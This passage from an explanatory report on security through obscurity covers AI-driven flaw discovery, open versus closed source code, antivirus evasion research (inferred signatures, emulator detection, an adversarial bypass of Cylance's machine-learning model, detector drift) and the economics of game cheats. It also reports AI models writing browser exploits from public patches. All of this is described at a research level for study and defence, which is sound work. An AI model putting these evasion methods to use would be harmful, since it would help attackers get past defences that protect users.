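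The browser as a whole did not become visibly safer. The number of flaws disclosed every six weeks rose from an average of 22 before the change to 30 afterwards, and the extended version, which hardly changed, had slightly fewer known flaws than the rapid one. This is good evidence that rapid change did little harm. But each release renewed only a tenth of the browser, so attackers could still use what they knew about the rest.

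The new code may also have had fewer flaws. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post about Mozilla's change, argued that developers felt less pressure to rush in unfinished features when the next release was only six weeks away, and that security reviews happened earlier. Mozilla moved to four-week releases in 2020, according to EPFL, so it evidently found the pace sustainable.

### Old flaws come to light

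In both of these studies, people had to do most of the learning, but AI systems can now do much of it. Their scores on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Lbath and colleagues looked for the effects in public records. The main international list of software flaws gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. From July to October, researchers reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Most of that increase reflects the general rise in entries, but old flaws also made up a larger share. The comparison by age covers only a small part of all software, because a flaw's age is recorded for most of the Linux kernel's entries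 but only 2–3% of the others. Only 2–3% of entries name an AI system as the finder, but this is a lower limit because most entries don't name any tool.

These records do not measure how long it takes for someone to find the first flaw in a new release, so they cannot show directly that the honeymoon is getting shorter. They do suggest that a lot of old code had stayed safe because nobody had time to read it carefully. ISRG's *Vulns and LLMs* makes this point about browsers. Firefox probably had more undiscovered flaws than Google's Chrome over the years, but it was still reasonably secure, partly because finding and exploiting flaws was difficult. AI is now doing a lot to close the gap.

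A flaw that one person finds may also stay secret for less time than before. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a web programming language, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw they find with AI as already public.

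Frequent releases also help attackers, because every security repair reveals where the old version was weak. Starting from public repairs, Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits within hours, and GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using information that was public when each came out. People who put off an update may be running a version whose flaws an AI model can work out from the new one.

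Attackers have not clearly sped up to match. Among flaws that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws listed within 90 days, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. But Joos reports that in VulnCheck's figures, the median time from disclosure to first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Both findings can be true, because the 90-day limit excludes most of the slow attacks that VulnCheck found speeding up. Lbath and colleagues suggest that their own figures may have held steady because defenders kept up with the extra flaws, or because attackers do not yet use AI on a large scale.

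### Opening or closing the code

In April 2026, the scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code after five years as an open-source business. Pumfleet wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that because AI can now scan code systematically, publishing it is like giving attackers the blueprints to a vault. The company released a separate open version for hobbyists, but it had already rewritten core parts of its commercial product, including the code that checks users' identities, so attackers can't simply rely on the open version.

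Discourse (2026), which makes software for online forums, replied that it would keep its source code open. It argued mainly that AI can also find flaws in compiled programs and running services, and that a web application already sends much of its code to the user's browser. Closing the source, it said, would mostly reduce the number of defenders who can inspect it. Discourse's scans examine hundreds of parts of the program separately. An AI agent must then prove each suspected flaw by writing a test that fails on a working copy, and it usually suggests a fix. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that the scans had found. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 on a subsidized subscription.

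Discourse also suspected that companies close their code mainly to hold off competitors. Discourse has its own commercial interest, since its business depends on customers trusting open code.

Anderson's formula helps explain the two companies' disagreement. Suppose flaws are four times as hard to find without the source code. If outsiders run 100 times as many tests as the staff, a closed system is only 3% harder to break than an open one. Cheap AI scans could let a small company do as much testing as all outsiders combined, which would make the closed system 2.5 times as hard to break as the open one. But if AI works almost as well without the source code, as Discourse claims, the closed system has almost no advantage, however much the staff test.

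Public records partly support the idea that owners gain most from AI scanning. Lbath and colleagues found that entries from vendors and projects about their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while entries from third parties rose 1.6 times. For several years before that, third-party entries had grown faster. Owners of open code can scan it too, so this finding does not by itself favor closed code.

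Finding flaws in open code helps only if somebody repairs them. By October 2026, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. By November, outside maintainers had fixed the flaws in 5% of the 3,216 reports it sent them directly and in 25% of the 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed first. Programs that sent fewer, carefully chosen reports had 58–94% of them fixed. Bulk reports did badly even before AI, but these programs covered different software, so the way of reporting may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, Anderson's symmetry depends on programmers fixing each flaw immediately, and many open-source projects are far from doing so.

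NHS England told staff to make all code repositories private by default from 11 May 2026, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Researchers had warned it that Mythos could find severe flaws in open-source software that the health service uses. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, told HSJ that restricting the code "will not improve security". *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026), a blog post whose author had helped to back up every repository, pointed out that other people already had copies.

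The closure may be temporary. Neowin's *Is this the end?* quotes a source who said that most repositories would be unavailable "until we're on top of that risk". Hiding code that people have already copied can do little to slow an attacker. But outsiders have no copy of new code, so keeping it private could give NHS England time to scan it and fix any flaws it finds.

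## Field records: antivirus and the malware that evades it

Most antivirus makers have never published their code, and malware writers hide theirs too. Each side has spent decades trying to find out what the other is hiding.

### How each side hides

Malware writers disguise programs by packing, encrypting and rewriting them. A packer compresses a program and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs. Encryption works similarly, with a key that can differ in every copy. Rewriting swaps instructions for others with the same effect, so even the restored code varies. Software can do all of this automatically, so one piece of malware can circulate as thousands of different files. *AVLeak* (Blackthorne, Bulazel and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate by the security company Symantec that almost a million new pieces of malware appeared every day.

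Antivirus products combine several ways of recognizing malware. Signatures are either patterns of bytes taken from known malware or hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file. A hash matches only exact copies, while a pattern can allow for gaps and alternatives to match a whole family of malware. An emulator briefly runs a suspicious file inside a simulated computer, where packed code may unpack itself and expose a known signature. Behavior monitoring checks running programs for harmful actions. Machine-learning detectors train on harmless and malicious software, then score each new file based on many features.

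Antivirus vendors keep the details of their products secret, but they have to install much of the product on customers' machines. An attacker can buy a copy and test malware on it before releasing any. Virus Bulletin's *Challenging conventional wisdom on byte signatures*, the summary of a 2010 conference talk, blamed the weakness of byte signatures on these "unlimited test runs" and not on the technique. Once defenders capture a piece of malware, they can likewise run it as often as they like on their own machines.

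### Learning signatures and emulators from outside

In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues tried to infer the signatures of five scanners from their verdicts alone. They used 9,969 malicious files that all five detected. One scanner was ClamAV, whose signatures are public, so they could check their results. About half of the byte patterns they inferred for ClamAV matched the real ones almost perfectly, and three quarters differed by at most 4%.

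The other four scanners were commercial products with secret signatures. Across all five, the method identified 38% of the signatures as byte patterns and 54% as hashes, and failed on 8%. It did worst on one commercial product, where it failed on a quarter of the signatures. Nobody could check the commercial results against the real signatures, but files that a scanner gave the same name usually produced similar patterns. Wressnegger and colleagues left out emulation and behavior monitoring, so they showed only that attackers can learn one layer of a product, which may not be enough to get past the rest.

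The researchers also showed that an attacker could use leaked signatures to make a scanner block or remove a victim's legitimate files. When they inserted their inferred byte patterns into harmless programs, 68% of the patterns still set off an alarm.

Secrecy kept some value because vendors used different signatures. Vendors share malware samples but not signatures, and only 5.2% of the inferred signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's. An attacker who learns one product's signature for a piece of malware therefore usually has to start again with the next product. This matters most for malware meant to spread widely, because someone attacking a single company needs to get past only the products it uses.

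Blackthorne and colleagues studied emulators in a similar way. They tested products from Kaspersky, AVG, VBA and Bitdefender. More than twenty other products used Bitdefender's engine under license. Consumer antivirus products report little besides the name of what they have detected, but the researchers used this feedback to find hundreds of traits that distinguish the emulators from a real computer, most in a few seconds each. Malware that recognizes such a trait can behave harmlessly until the emulator has finished. The researchers made 20 test files that did this. The emulators caught none of them, and all 20 released their malware on a real machine.

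Reading the products' code would have taken much longer. Blackthorne and colleagues rated antivirus software among the hardest kinds to reverse-engineer and noted that frequent updates may force attackers to repeat the analysis. Bulazel (2018), one of the same researchers, described the tools and methods used in more than nine months of work on Windows Defender. That project covered far more than a list of telltale traits, so the times are not directly comparable. As in the 2021 WhibOx contest, making code hard to read did little to stop attackers who could succeed without reading it.

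EvilBunny, an advanced piece of malware that a researcher described in 2014, already checked for antivirus emulators. It did not run if its file had the name that Bitdefender's emulator gave to the files it tested. It also checked for a second name, which Blackthorne and colleagues believe Kaspersky's emulator had generated at random. If they are right, the second check was useless, because that emulator generated a new name for every scan.

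Kaspersky's product also randomized two other traits, but the researchers noticed no randomization in the other three products. The researchers recommended much more randomization. Random names and settings take little effort to add and would stop any attack that relies on a fixed value. They would not help where an emulator imitates Windows incorrectly, because an attacker can still check for the mistake.

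Neither paper reports a reply from the vendors or a date for any repair. A case from 2019 supplies both.

### A hidden bias in a commercial model

Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that relied mainly on machine learning. Its model used 7,000 features to score each file from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that the model gave much higher scores to files with certain traits of a popular computer game. When the two researchers, who said they were not AI experts, added those traits to a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to +999. The same change hid all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

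SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* traced the bias to an exemption Cylance's programmers had made for the game, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Secrecy may have kept attackers from noticing the exemption, but it also kept outside experts from warning the company.

Cylance had obfuscated its code and encrypted the model. But as with DVDs, the customer's machine had to hold everything needed to use them, so the researchers could study a working copy. One of them, Adi Ashkenazy, said the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They had chosen Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike, a rival product, but found that harder. CrowdStrike may have escaped the test because the company controlled who could get a copy,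 so its absence isn't evidence that its model was better.

Skylight published on 18 July without warning Cylance first, because it did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Cylance confirmed the problem the same day. On 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal. It said it had already fixed its cloud-based scoring and would update customers' machines within days. The company added checks for tampering, adjusted the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

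In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center was more cautious. It gave the attack's reported success rate as about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests, and considered the attack easy at either rate. It expected the fix to stop the published version and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", because researchers had easily fooled similar models in other fields. On 7 September, 51 days after the bypass was published, Skylight said that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

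If attackers needed a week after each repair to find a new bypass, and Cylance fixed each one in three days, as it did in the cloud, attacks would work 30% of the time. If repairs took 51 days, the shortest possible wait for home users, attacks would work 88% of the time. The real figures depend on whether the repair slowed the next attacker. Ashkenazy expected attackers to get around a quick fix easily if it blocked only the known trick, and thought that removing the bias would mean choosing new features and retraining the model. Cylance's changes went further than a simple block, but nobody published a timed second attempt to bypass the product.

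### How fast an unchanged detector ages

Skylight listed infrequent updates as one advantage of machine learning, since a vendor could supposedly train a model once and use it for years. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested how well two well-known research detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, perform over time, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

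They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of malware caught. The formula is *F1* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect detector scores 1. When they divided the apps at random into training and test sets, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

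Randomly dividing programs into training and test sets overstates how well a detector works, because malware comes in families of closely related programs. Almost every family has at least one member in the training set, so the detector has already seen a relative of nearly all the malware in the test set. In real use, it has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained. Test sets with too much malware also inflate a detector's score, because they contain fewer harmless apps that could set off false alarms. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on a random division.

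To compare detectors over a longer period, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT. If *f*ₖ is the score in month *k* of *N* months, then

AUT = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 0.6. A detector that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT, so the measure doesn't show when a detector needs replacing. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a deep-learning detector 0.64. Yet DREBIN did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months. DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones.

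The researchers then retrained the detectors every month on newly labeled apps, choosing the ones each detector was least certain about. The working days in the table are based on an estimate they cite that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand.

| New apps labeled over two years | Days of labeling | DREBIN's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
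| 3,589 (5%) | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 225 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For DREBIN, nine days of labeling brought more than half of the improvement that 900 days did, but even complete retraining left both detectors well short of their scores on the random division. The table's figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they depend on correct labels being available every month. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that true labels usually arrive late, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

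Later studies cover more years. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 for *McNdroid*. They trained detectors on the earliest apps, using either each app's contents or its behavior in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs. The table gives the average F1 scores for one common type of model.

| Information used | Apps from about the same time | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
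|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the app | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Behavior in a sandbox | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Best combination | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Most of the loss came early. Information about malware's behavior lost usefulness at least as badly as information about its contents, although one might expect malware to change its appearance more readily than its actions. Combining kinds of information helped in the later years, but Kamol and colleagues picked the best combination separately for each period, which a vendor could not do in advance.

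The fall in F1 probably exaggerates how much the detectors worsened. Another measure is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious app as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For the model that used the apps' contents, this fell from 98% at first to 84% for 2018–2025. That model could still rank apps fairly well, so a vendor might have recovered some of the lost performance by changing the score at which it raised an alarm. For the model that used the apps' behavior, the same measure fell from 94% to 65%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

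Detectors built on language models may lose accuracy more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) compares a group of AI agents with older detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One older detector's accuracy fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021, while the agents' accuracy stayed between 87% and 92%. But the language model behind the agents had probably trained on text from after 2021, which may have included descriptions of the malware in the test. Pendlebury and colleagues' rules exclude this kind of knowledge of the future.

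### Ordinary change and deliberate evasion

Researchers call this aging "concept drift", and it has several causes. Harmless apps change as Android gains new functions, old malware families die out, and criminals find new ways to make money. Malware writers also change their programs to avoid detection. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) consider drift in malware at least partly linked to evasion, and samples with known dates are not enough to separate the two.

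Few attackers, if any, were probably trying to evade DREBIN or MaMaDroid in particular, since both were research projects and a criminal in 2015 would have worried about commercial scanners instead. Attackers' learning therefore probably explains little of the fall in the two detectors' scores. A widely used detector would face evasion aimed at it as well as whatever lowered these scores, and might become ineffective faster.

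The data also leave out the most successful evasion. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Kamol and colleagues used the same rule. A malicious app that no product flagged would therefore count as harmless in both studies, and a detector that caught it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues trained a program to disguise Android malware. The program received only the target detector's classification of each file as harmless or malicious, not a score for how suspicious the file was. Even with the score hidden, it got an average of 78.8% of its samples past seven research detectors.

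The program could also use what it learned from one detector against another. McFadden and colleagues trained it against a stand-in for the target detector. Applying its general method to the target then succeeded 82% more often than reusing the individual files that had fooled the stand-in. A vendor that blocks each disguised file it finds would therefore still leave the attacker with the more effective general method.

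Training a detector on disguised samples cut the success of two attacks to below 17%, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. The protection weakened as attackers became able to make kinds of changes that the detector had not been trained against. Ordinary retraining on new apps restored the accuracy that the hardened detector had lost as software changed, but made it easier to fool. A vendor that updates its model every month may therefore keep up with new software while becoming more vulnerable to attackers who study the model. McFadden and colleagues avoided this problem by combining ordinary retraining with training on disguised samples.

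### How long malware's disguises last

Malware writers also depend on obfuscation and random keys. Packed malware has to carry the routine that restores it, and that routine can be used to detect the whole family. One signature that Wressnegger and colleagues inferred matched the decryption routine of the Swizzor family. According to Virus Bulletin, software that built signatures automatically needed only 19 Swizzor samples to produce a signature that detected more than 1,000 other samples.

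Disguises can also work for a long time. Wressnegger and colleagues cite researchers who used common obfuscation methods to get malware past ten commercial Android antivirus products in 2013. When the researchers tried the same methods a year later, after publishing them, the methods still worked. It is unclear why the vendors had not responded, but they may have had little reason to if few criminals were using those methods at the time.

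A disguised file and the method that made it can evade detection for very different lengths of time. Once one antivirus vendor receives the file, it can share it with others, and a hash is enough to block exact copies. The malware writer can then run the packer again with almost no effort. The writer has to do new work only if a signature covers the packer's own routine or a detector ignores the packing. The value of a packing service therefore depends on its method, and the age of the oldest undetected file is a poor measure of that value.

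Antivirus verdicts take a year to settle, which suggests that scanners are still learning to recognize some disguised files months after they first appear. For most files, a year is an upper limit on how long the disguise works, not the typical time, and some of the changed verdicts may be corrections of false alarms. The estimate also covers only files that somebody submits. Blackthorne and colleagues found a file, hosted on a Thai school's website, whose makers knew in detail how AVG's emulator worked. One of its two programs had first reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, in late 2012. More than two years later, the file was still on the website and nobody had ever submitted the second program.

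*Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware writers often submit early versions of their malware to public detection tools. They learn whether the malware evades detection, but they may also give defenders a sample before the attack begins.

Defenders can use what attackers have learned about a defense to detect them. Malware that checks for a particular emulator has to contain some description of that emulator. Blackthorne and colleagues searched the web for such descriptions and found numerous malware samples. Wressnegger and colleagues inferred a commercial signature that consisted largely of the Windows product key of a well-known research sandbox. Several malicious programs looked for that key so that they could hide from the sandbox, and the vendor used it to detect them.

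### Behavior, the cloud and the cost of testing

The large number of disguised files pushed antivirus vendors to use more than signatures. Blackthorne and colleagues argued that antivirus software also had to run files to see what they contained and did. Attackers responded with malware that does nothing harmful when it seems to be under observation. A study that Blackthorne and colleagues cite found evasive behavior in over 80% of malware in the second half of 2015. Moirae's agents had the same problem, catching only about 77% of the malicious apps from 2021, partly because some apps did nothing harmful during the test.

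This trick works less well against a defense that watches programs on the victim's own machine, because the malware has to act there to be useful. The alarm may come after some of the damage is done, so the defender also needs to respond quickly.

Antivirus checks that run in the cloud make it riskier for malware writers to test a disguise. Blackthorne and colleagues disconnected their test computer from the internet so that the antivirus products could not send the files to their makers or download updates. A malware writer can do the same if the product can run its full check offline. If part of the check runs only on the vendor's servers, the writer has to submit the file to learn the result, and a failed test may ruin the disguise. The vendor can also watch for someone who submits many slightly different versions of one file, and can change the model without waiting for customers to update.

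Cloud checks therefore prevent attackers from running the unlimited private tests that made hidden signatures so easy to infer. But attackers still learn whether the product blocked the file. McFadden and colleagues' program needed only that feedback, although it queried research detectors that never reported it to anyone.

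## Field records: cheat prices and downtime across eleven games

In online games, the computer's owner installs the cheat and tries to keep it running, according to the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*. Game companies therefore face man-at-the-end attackers, whereas antivirus vendors can usually count on the owner wanting malware removed. Many cheaters buy their cheats from websites that advertise prices and often report whether each cheat is working, so researchers can estimate what it costs to get past each game's defenses.

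### How cheats work

An online shooting game runs partly on the company's server and partly on each player's machine. The player's machine has to draw the scene without delay, so it often holds information the player isn't meant to see yet, such as the position of an opponent behind a wall. A wallhack reads these positions from memory and shows the hidden opponents on screen. An aimbot uses the positions to aim the player's gun.

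Some cheats insert code into the game, while others run as separate programs and read the game's memory. Either way, the cheat maker has to find where the game stores each value, and a game update may move it. Windows normally keeps ordinary programs out of one another's memory. Code in the kernel can read almost any memory, but Windows normally loads code there only if Microsoft has signed it. Anti-cheat companies can get their code signed but cheat makers can't, so cheat makers often exploit flaws in other companies' signed drivers, the programs that let Windows operate hardware.

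Other cheats avoid these restrictions. A pixelbot looks for an enemy's outline on the screen and moves the mouse toward it. Other cheats use cards that plug into the computer and read its memory without going through the processor. A full set of this hardware can cost more than $1,000, according to *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, an article by Koskinas, a member of the anti-cheat team at Riot, which makes the shooting game Valorant.

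### What anti-cheat hides and what it enforces

Anti-cheat software combines concealment, which becomes less effective as cheat makers learn about it, with enforcement, which still restricts cheat makers who know how it works.

| Measure | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated code | Makes the game and the anti-cheat hard to understand | Concealment |
| Delayed bans | Hide which action gave the cheater away | Concealment |
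| Scanning | Looks for known cheats and the tools used to make them | Both: the scan is enforcement, but it works better if cheat makers don't know what it looks for |
| Integrity checks | Compare the game's files and memory with correct versions | Mostly enforcement |
| Kernel drivers | Stop other programs from reading or changing the game | Mostly enforcement |
| Hardware bans | Shut out a cheater's machine as well as the account | Mostly enforcement |

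Companies keep the details of most of these measures secret. In *Game Security*, an overview for the security firm NCC Group, Appleby (2020) called obscurity one of the fundamental tools of anti-cheat, but thought that protecting the software on a player's machine slows cheat makers only a little because they control the machine.

Code running in the kernel can protect data even when everyone knows the method. *Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 conference talk by the Birmingham researchers Collins, Muench and Chothia, explained how Vanguard, Riot's anti-cheat system, hides the positions of enemies in Valorant. Vanguard keeps a second map of the game's memory and lets only approved parts of the game use it. A cheat maker who has seen the talk knows the second map exists, but still has to get past the kernel code that controls access to it.

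The same talk described a moving-target defense called QB, which gives each player a different version of the game and replaces it at fairly regular intervals. Each version stores values in different places and uses different keys. Cheat makers must either produce a separate cheat for every version or write one that finds the values by itself. Collins and colleagues considered both options time-consuming and the second also hard, but they did not measure how much QB delayed cheat makers. A cheat that finds the values by itself may also keep working when the version changes.

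Riot also requires some suspicious players to turn on security features built into Windows before they can play. *Vanguard x VALORANT*, by Riot employee Chavez, names these features and explains what each blocks. Riot can publish these details because cheaters who know about a requirement still have to meet it.

Hardware bans make a failed attempt more expensive, since a banned cheater can't just open a new account. Riot's anti-cheat chief said the bans expire after four months, according to TweakTown's *Redditor buys a used Ryzen 7 5800X3D, gets locked out of Valorant* (2026), which reports on a player who bought a used processor from a cheater. Cheat sites also sell programs that disguise a machine's identity. The talk *Playing Dirty Without Cheating* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes how one of the researchers copied the hardware identity of his professor's computer and got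 the professor banned. The researchers argued that any protection against this trick would make hardware bans much weaker. Bans last longer in South Korea, where players need a national identity number and a banned cheater has to buy a new identity.

### Bans that come late

Delayed bans hide feedback from cheat makers. Chavez writes that Riot often detects a cheater immediately but waits before acting. If bans came at once, a cheat maker could change one thing, open a new account, see whether the ban came again, and repeat until the cheat went undetected. Koskinas adds that without such delays Riot would "quickly run out of tricks".

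Suppose a cheat has sixteen parts and the anti-cheat reacts to one of them. With instant bans, a cheat maker can test half of the remaining parts each time and find the detected one in four tests, perhaps in an afternoon. If bans come in monthly waves, four tests in a row take four months. But the cheat maker can also plan all four tests in advance and run them at the same time on four accounts, which takes one month. Hardware bans make this more expensive, because each account may need its own machine. The delay therefore slows cheat makers most when they have few spare accounts and machines.

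Delayed bans hurt honest players. The median Valorant cheater in 2024 completed six games before being banned. Each game has nine other players, so one such cheater can spoil the game for up to 54 people. Some of the delay is not deliberate, because Riot also needs time to detect some cheats. Riot planned to give back the ranking points that players had lost to cheaters.

Neither article compares delayed bans with instant ones, so Riot's account explains the policy but does not show how much time it gains. The Birmingham researchers tried many kinds of cheating and reported that delayed and unannounced bans made it hard to know whether they had been banned and why. But they still worked out part of Vanguard's method by examining a copy of the computer's memory saved after a crash, so withholding feedback does little against someone who can study the software directly.

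Secrecy and delay also did not keep cheating down when Riot stopped updating its defenses. Riot releases no updates during its holiday break, and over the break that ended in January 2025, the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater rose to 10% in Brazil, the worst case. The share fell below 1% worldwide after updates resumed. Koskinas attributes the rise to the lack of new detection methods, which fits the idea that these defenses weaken quickly without updates. But players also have more time to cheat during the holidays.

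### Eighty sites and eleven games

*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on what defenses cost attackers. It covers 80 sites that sell cheats, mostly based in Europe and North America. A month's subscription cost between $10 and $240. Selling cheats is legal in most countries, and several sites that lost copyright cases to game companies stayed in business.

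Collins and colleagues estimated that the sites had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and earned $12.8–73.2 million a year. They assumed that 0.7% to 4% of visits led to a sale, as on ordinary shopping sites. The estimate may be low. In one court case, payment records showed that a site had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, when the same method would have predicted at most 3,699.

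The researchers then ran 14 tests on the defenses of 11 popular shooting games, using the techniques that cheats depend on but no real cheats. For example, they altered the game's files, inserted harmless code or loaded a driver with a known flaw. They recorded whether the game blocked the attempt, crashed or banned them. They then ranked the games by how many techniques each stopped and how severely it responded.

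They also checked the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to see how often cheats worked. The table lists the games from the strongest defense to the weakest, with Counter-Strike 2 and Team Fortress 2 tied.

| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Cheats followed | Mean uptime | Median uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from startup | 17 | 50% | 53% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 29 | 70% | 85% |
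| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 9 | 88% | 100% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 16 | 83% | 89% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 17 | 83% | 94% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 10 | 74% | 100% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 25 | 77% | 97% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 15 | 72% | 100% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 11 | 86% | 97% |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Battlefield 1 | Server only | 3 | 98% | 100% |

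User mode is the level at which most programs run. Battlefield 1 had no separate anti-cheat program on the player's machine, so it served as a control.

Games with stronger defenses tended to have cheats with higher mean prices (correlation 0.948) and lower uptime (−0.765). A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Price had almost no correlation with the number of players (−0.101), so sellers don't seem to charge more simply because a game is popular.

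Every game had cheats on sale, and in every game except Rainbow Six Siege at least one cheat stayed up for the whole period. A buyer with a subscription to one Valorant cheat could expect it to work about half the time, but could probably have cheated throughout by switching between sellers. Downtime makes cheating more expensive and inconvenient without necessarily preventing it.

### Testing the correlations

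Eleven games are a small sample. If they were a random sample of all such games, the true correlation between strength and uptime could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.3 to −0.94, and the correlation between strength and price anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99. The games are also not fully independent, because they shared eight anti-cheat systems.

The relationship with uptime depends heavily on the games at the two ends of the ranking. Among the six in the middle, mean uptime tends to be higher for the stronger defenses, from 88% for Battlefield 2042 down to 72% for Warzone. This is partly because a few cheats were down almost all the time, which lowers the mean but not the median. The medians follow the ranking a little better, though Battlefield 2042 is still out of place.

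The price correlation is probably weaker for individual cheats than for the averages. Collins and colleagues used each game's mean price because individual prices varied too much between sites. One site charged an average of about $14 a month and another $128. If the expensive sites concentrate on well-defended games, some of the difference in price between games may reflect the seller rather than the defense.

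Some of the smaller correlations also contain an error. The study reports that price rises with a game's age (0.443) while defense strength falls with it (−0.297). This is mathematically impossible if strength and price correlate at 0.948 across the same games. A misplaced minus sign would explain the error and would not affect the main results.

Uptime figures come from the sellers, who want their products to look reliable but also have a reason to be honest, since banned customers leave bad reviews. If bans are delayed, a seller may not yet know that the anti-cheat has detected a cheat, so "working" may just mean that nobody has been banned yet. Some downtime has little to do with the strength of the defense. After one small update to The Finals, half of the monitored cheats for the game went down within a day. A game that changes often will probably have more downtime than one with equally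 strong defenses that rarely changes.

Even with these problems, the results fit the view that stronger defenses raise attackers' costs. This is plausible because a cheat that has to defeat more protections should take more work to build and maintain. Chamberlain, VALORANT's anti-cheat lead, gave the same reasoning for Riot's strategy in his article *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*, arguing that expensive cheats would limit the number of cheaters.

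Riot's later experience shows that attackers can also switch to a different kind of cheat. Koskinas reports that cheaters in Brazil turned to pixelbots because Vanguard had made cheats that alter the game's memory harder to use. Cheaters in North America turned to expensive hardware. Pixelbots are cheap and easy to detect, but they can still give a large advantage. Collins and colleagues left out hardware cheats, so the prices they collected do not include the most expensive response to a strong defense.

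### Why the study doesn't measure secrecy

Only one of the 14 tests measured obfuscation, by calculating how random the contents of the game's main program file looked. This can show that a file is compressed or encrypted, but not how long an expert would need to understand it. The other 13 tests mostly measured enforcement, such as whether the game blocked inserted code or banned the player's hardware, so a game could rank near the top with little concealment.

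Delayed bans might have lowered a game's rank, because the researchers gave each game only two full matches to react. They recorded some delayed bans but could have missed a ban that came weeks later. The signatures of known cheats are among the things companies try hardest to keep secret, but the researchers left out scans for them because they did not want to buy real cheats and use them against other players.

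The games with the strongest defenses, Valorant and Fortnite, also ran anti-cheat with privileged access in the kernel, and the three lowest-ranked games did not. If Valorant's cheats cost more, the reason could be its kernel driver, its secrecy, its frequent updates or all of these together. Comparing it with Battlefield 1 doesn't separate these explanations, because Battlefield 1 lacked both a kernel driver and a hidden anti-cheat program on the player's machine. Overwatch 2 had no kernel access, yet it ranked sixth and its cheats were expensive, so kernel access isn't the only factor. But the game also banned players for lighter offenses than other games did and required a new phone number for each account, and neither measure depends on secrecy.

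Nearly all game companies keep their detection methods secret, so the study had little variation in secrecy to compare. Experiments with students have shown that some kinds of obfuscation slow attackers down, but these prices don't show how much obfuscation adds to the cost of a commercial cheat. A better test would track the price and uptime of one game's cheats before and after somebody published the game's detection methods. The 2025 talk about Vanguard created an opportunity for such a test.

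### Withholding the positions

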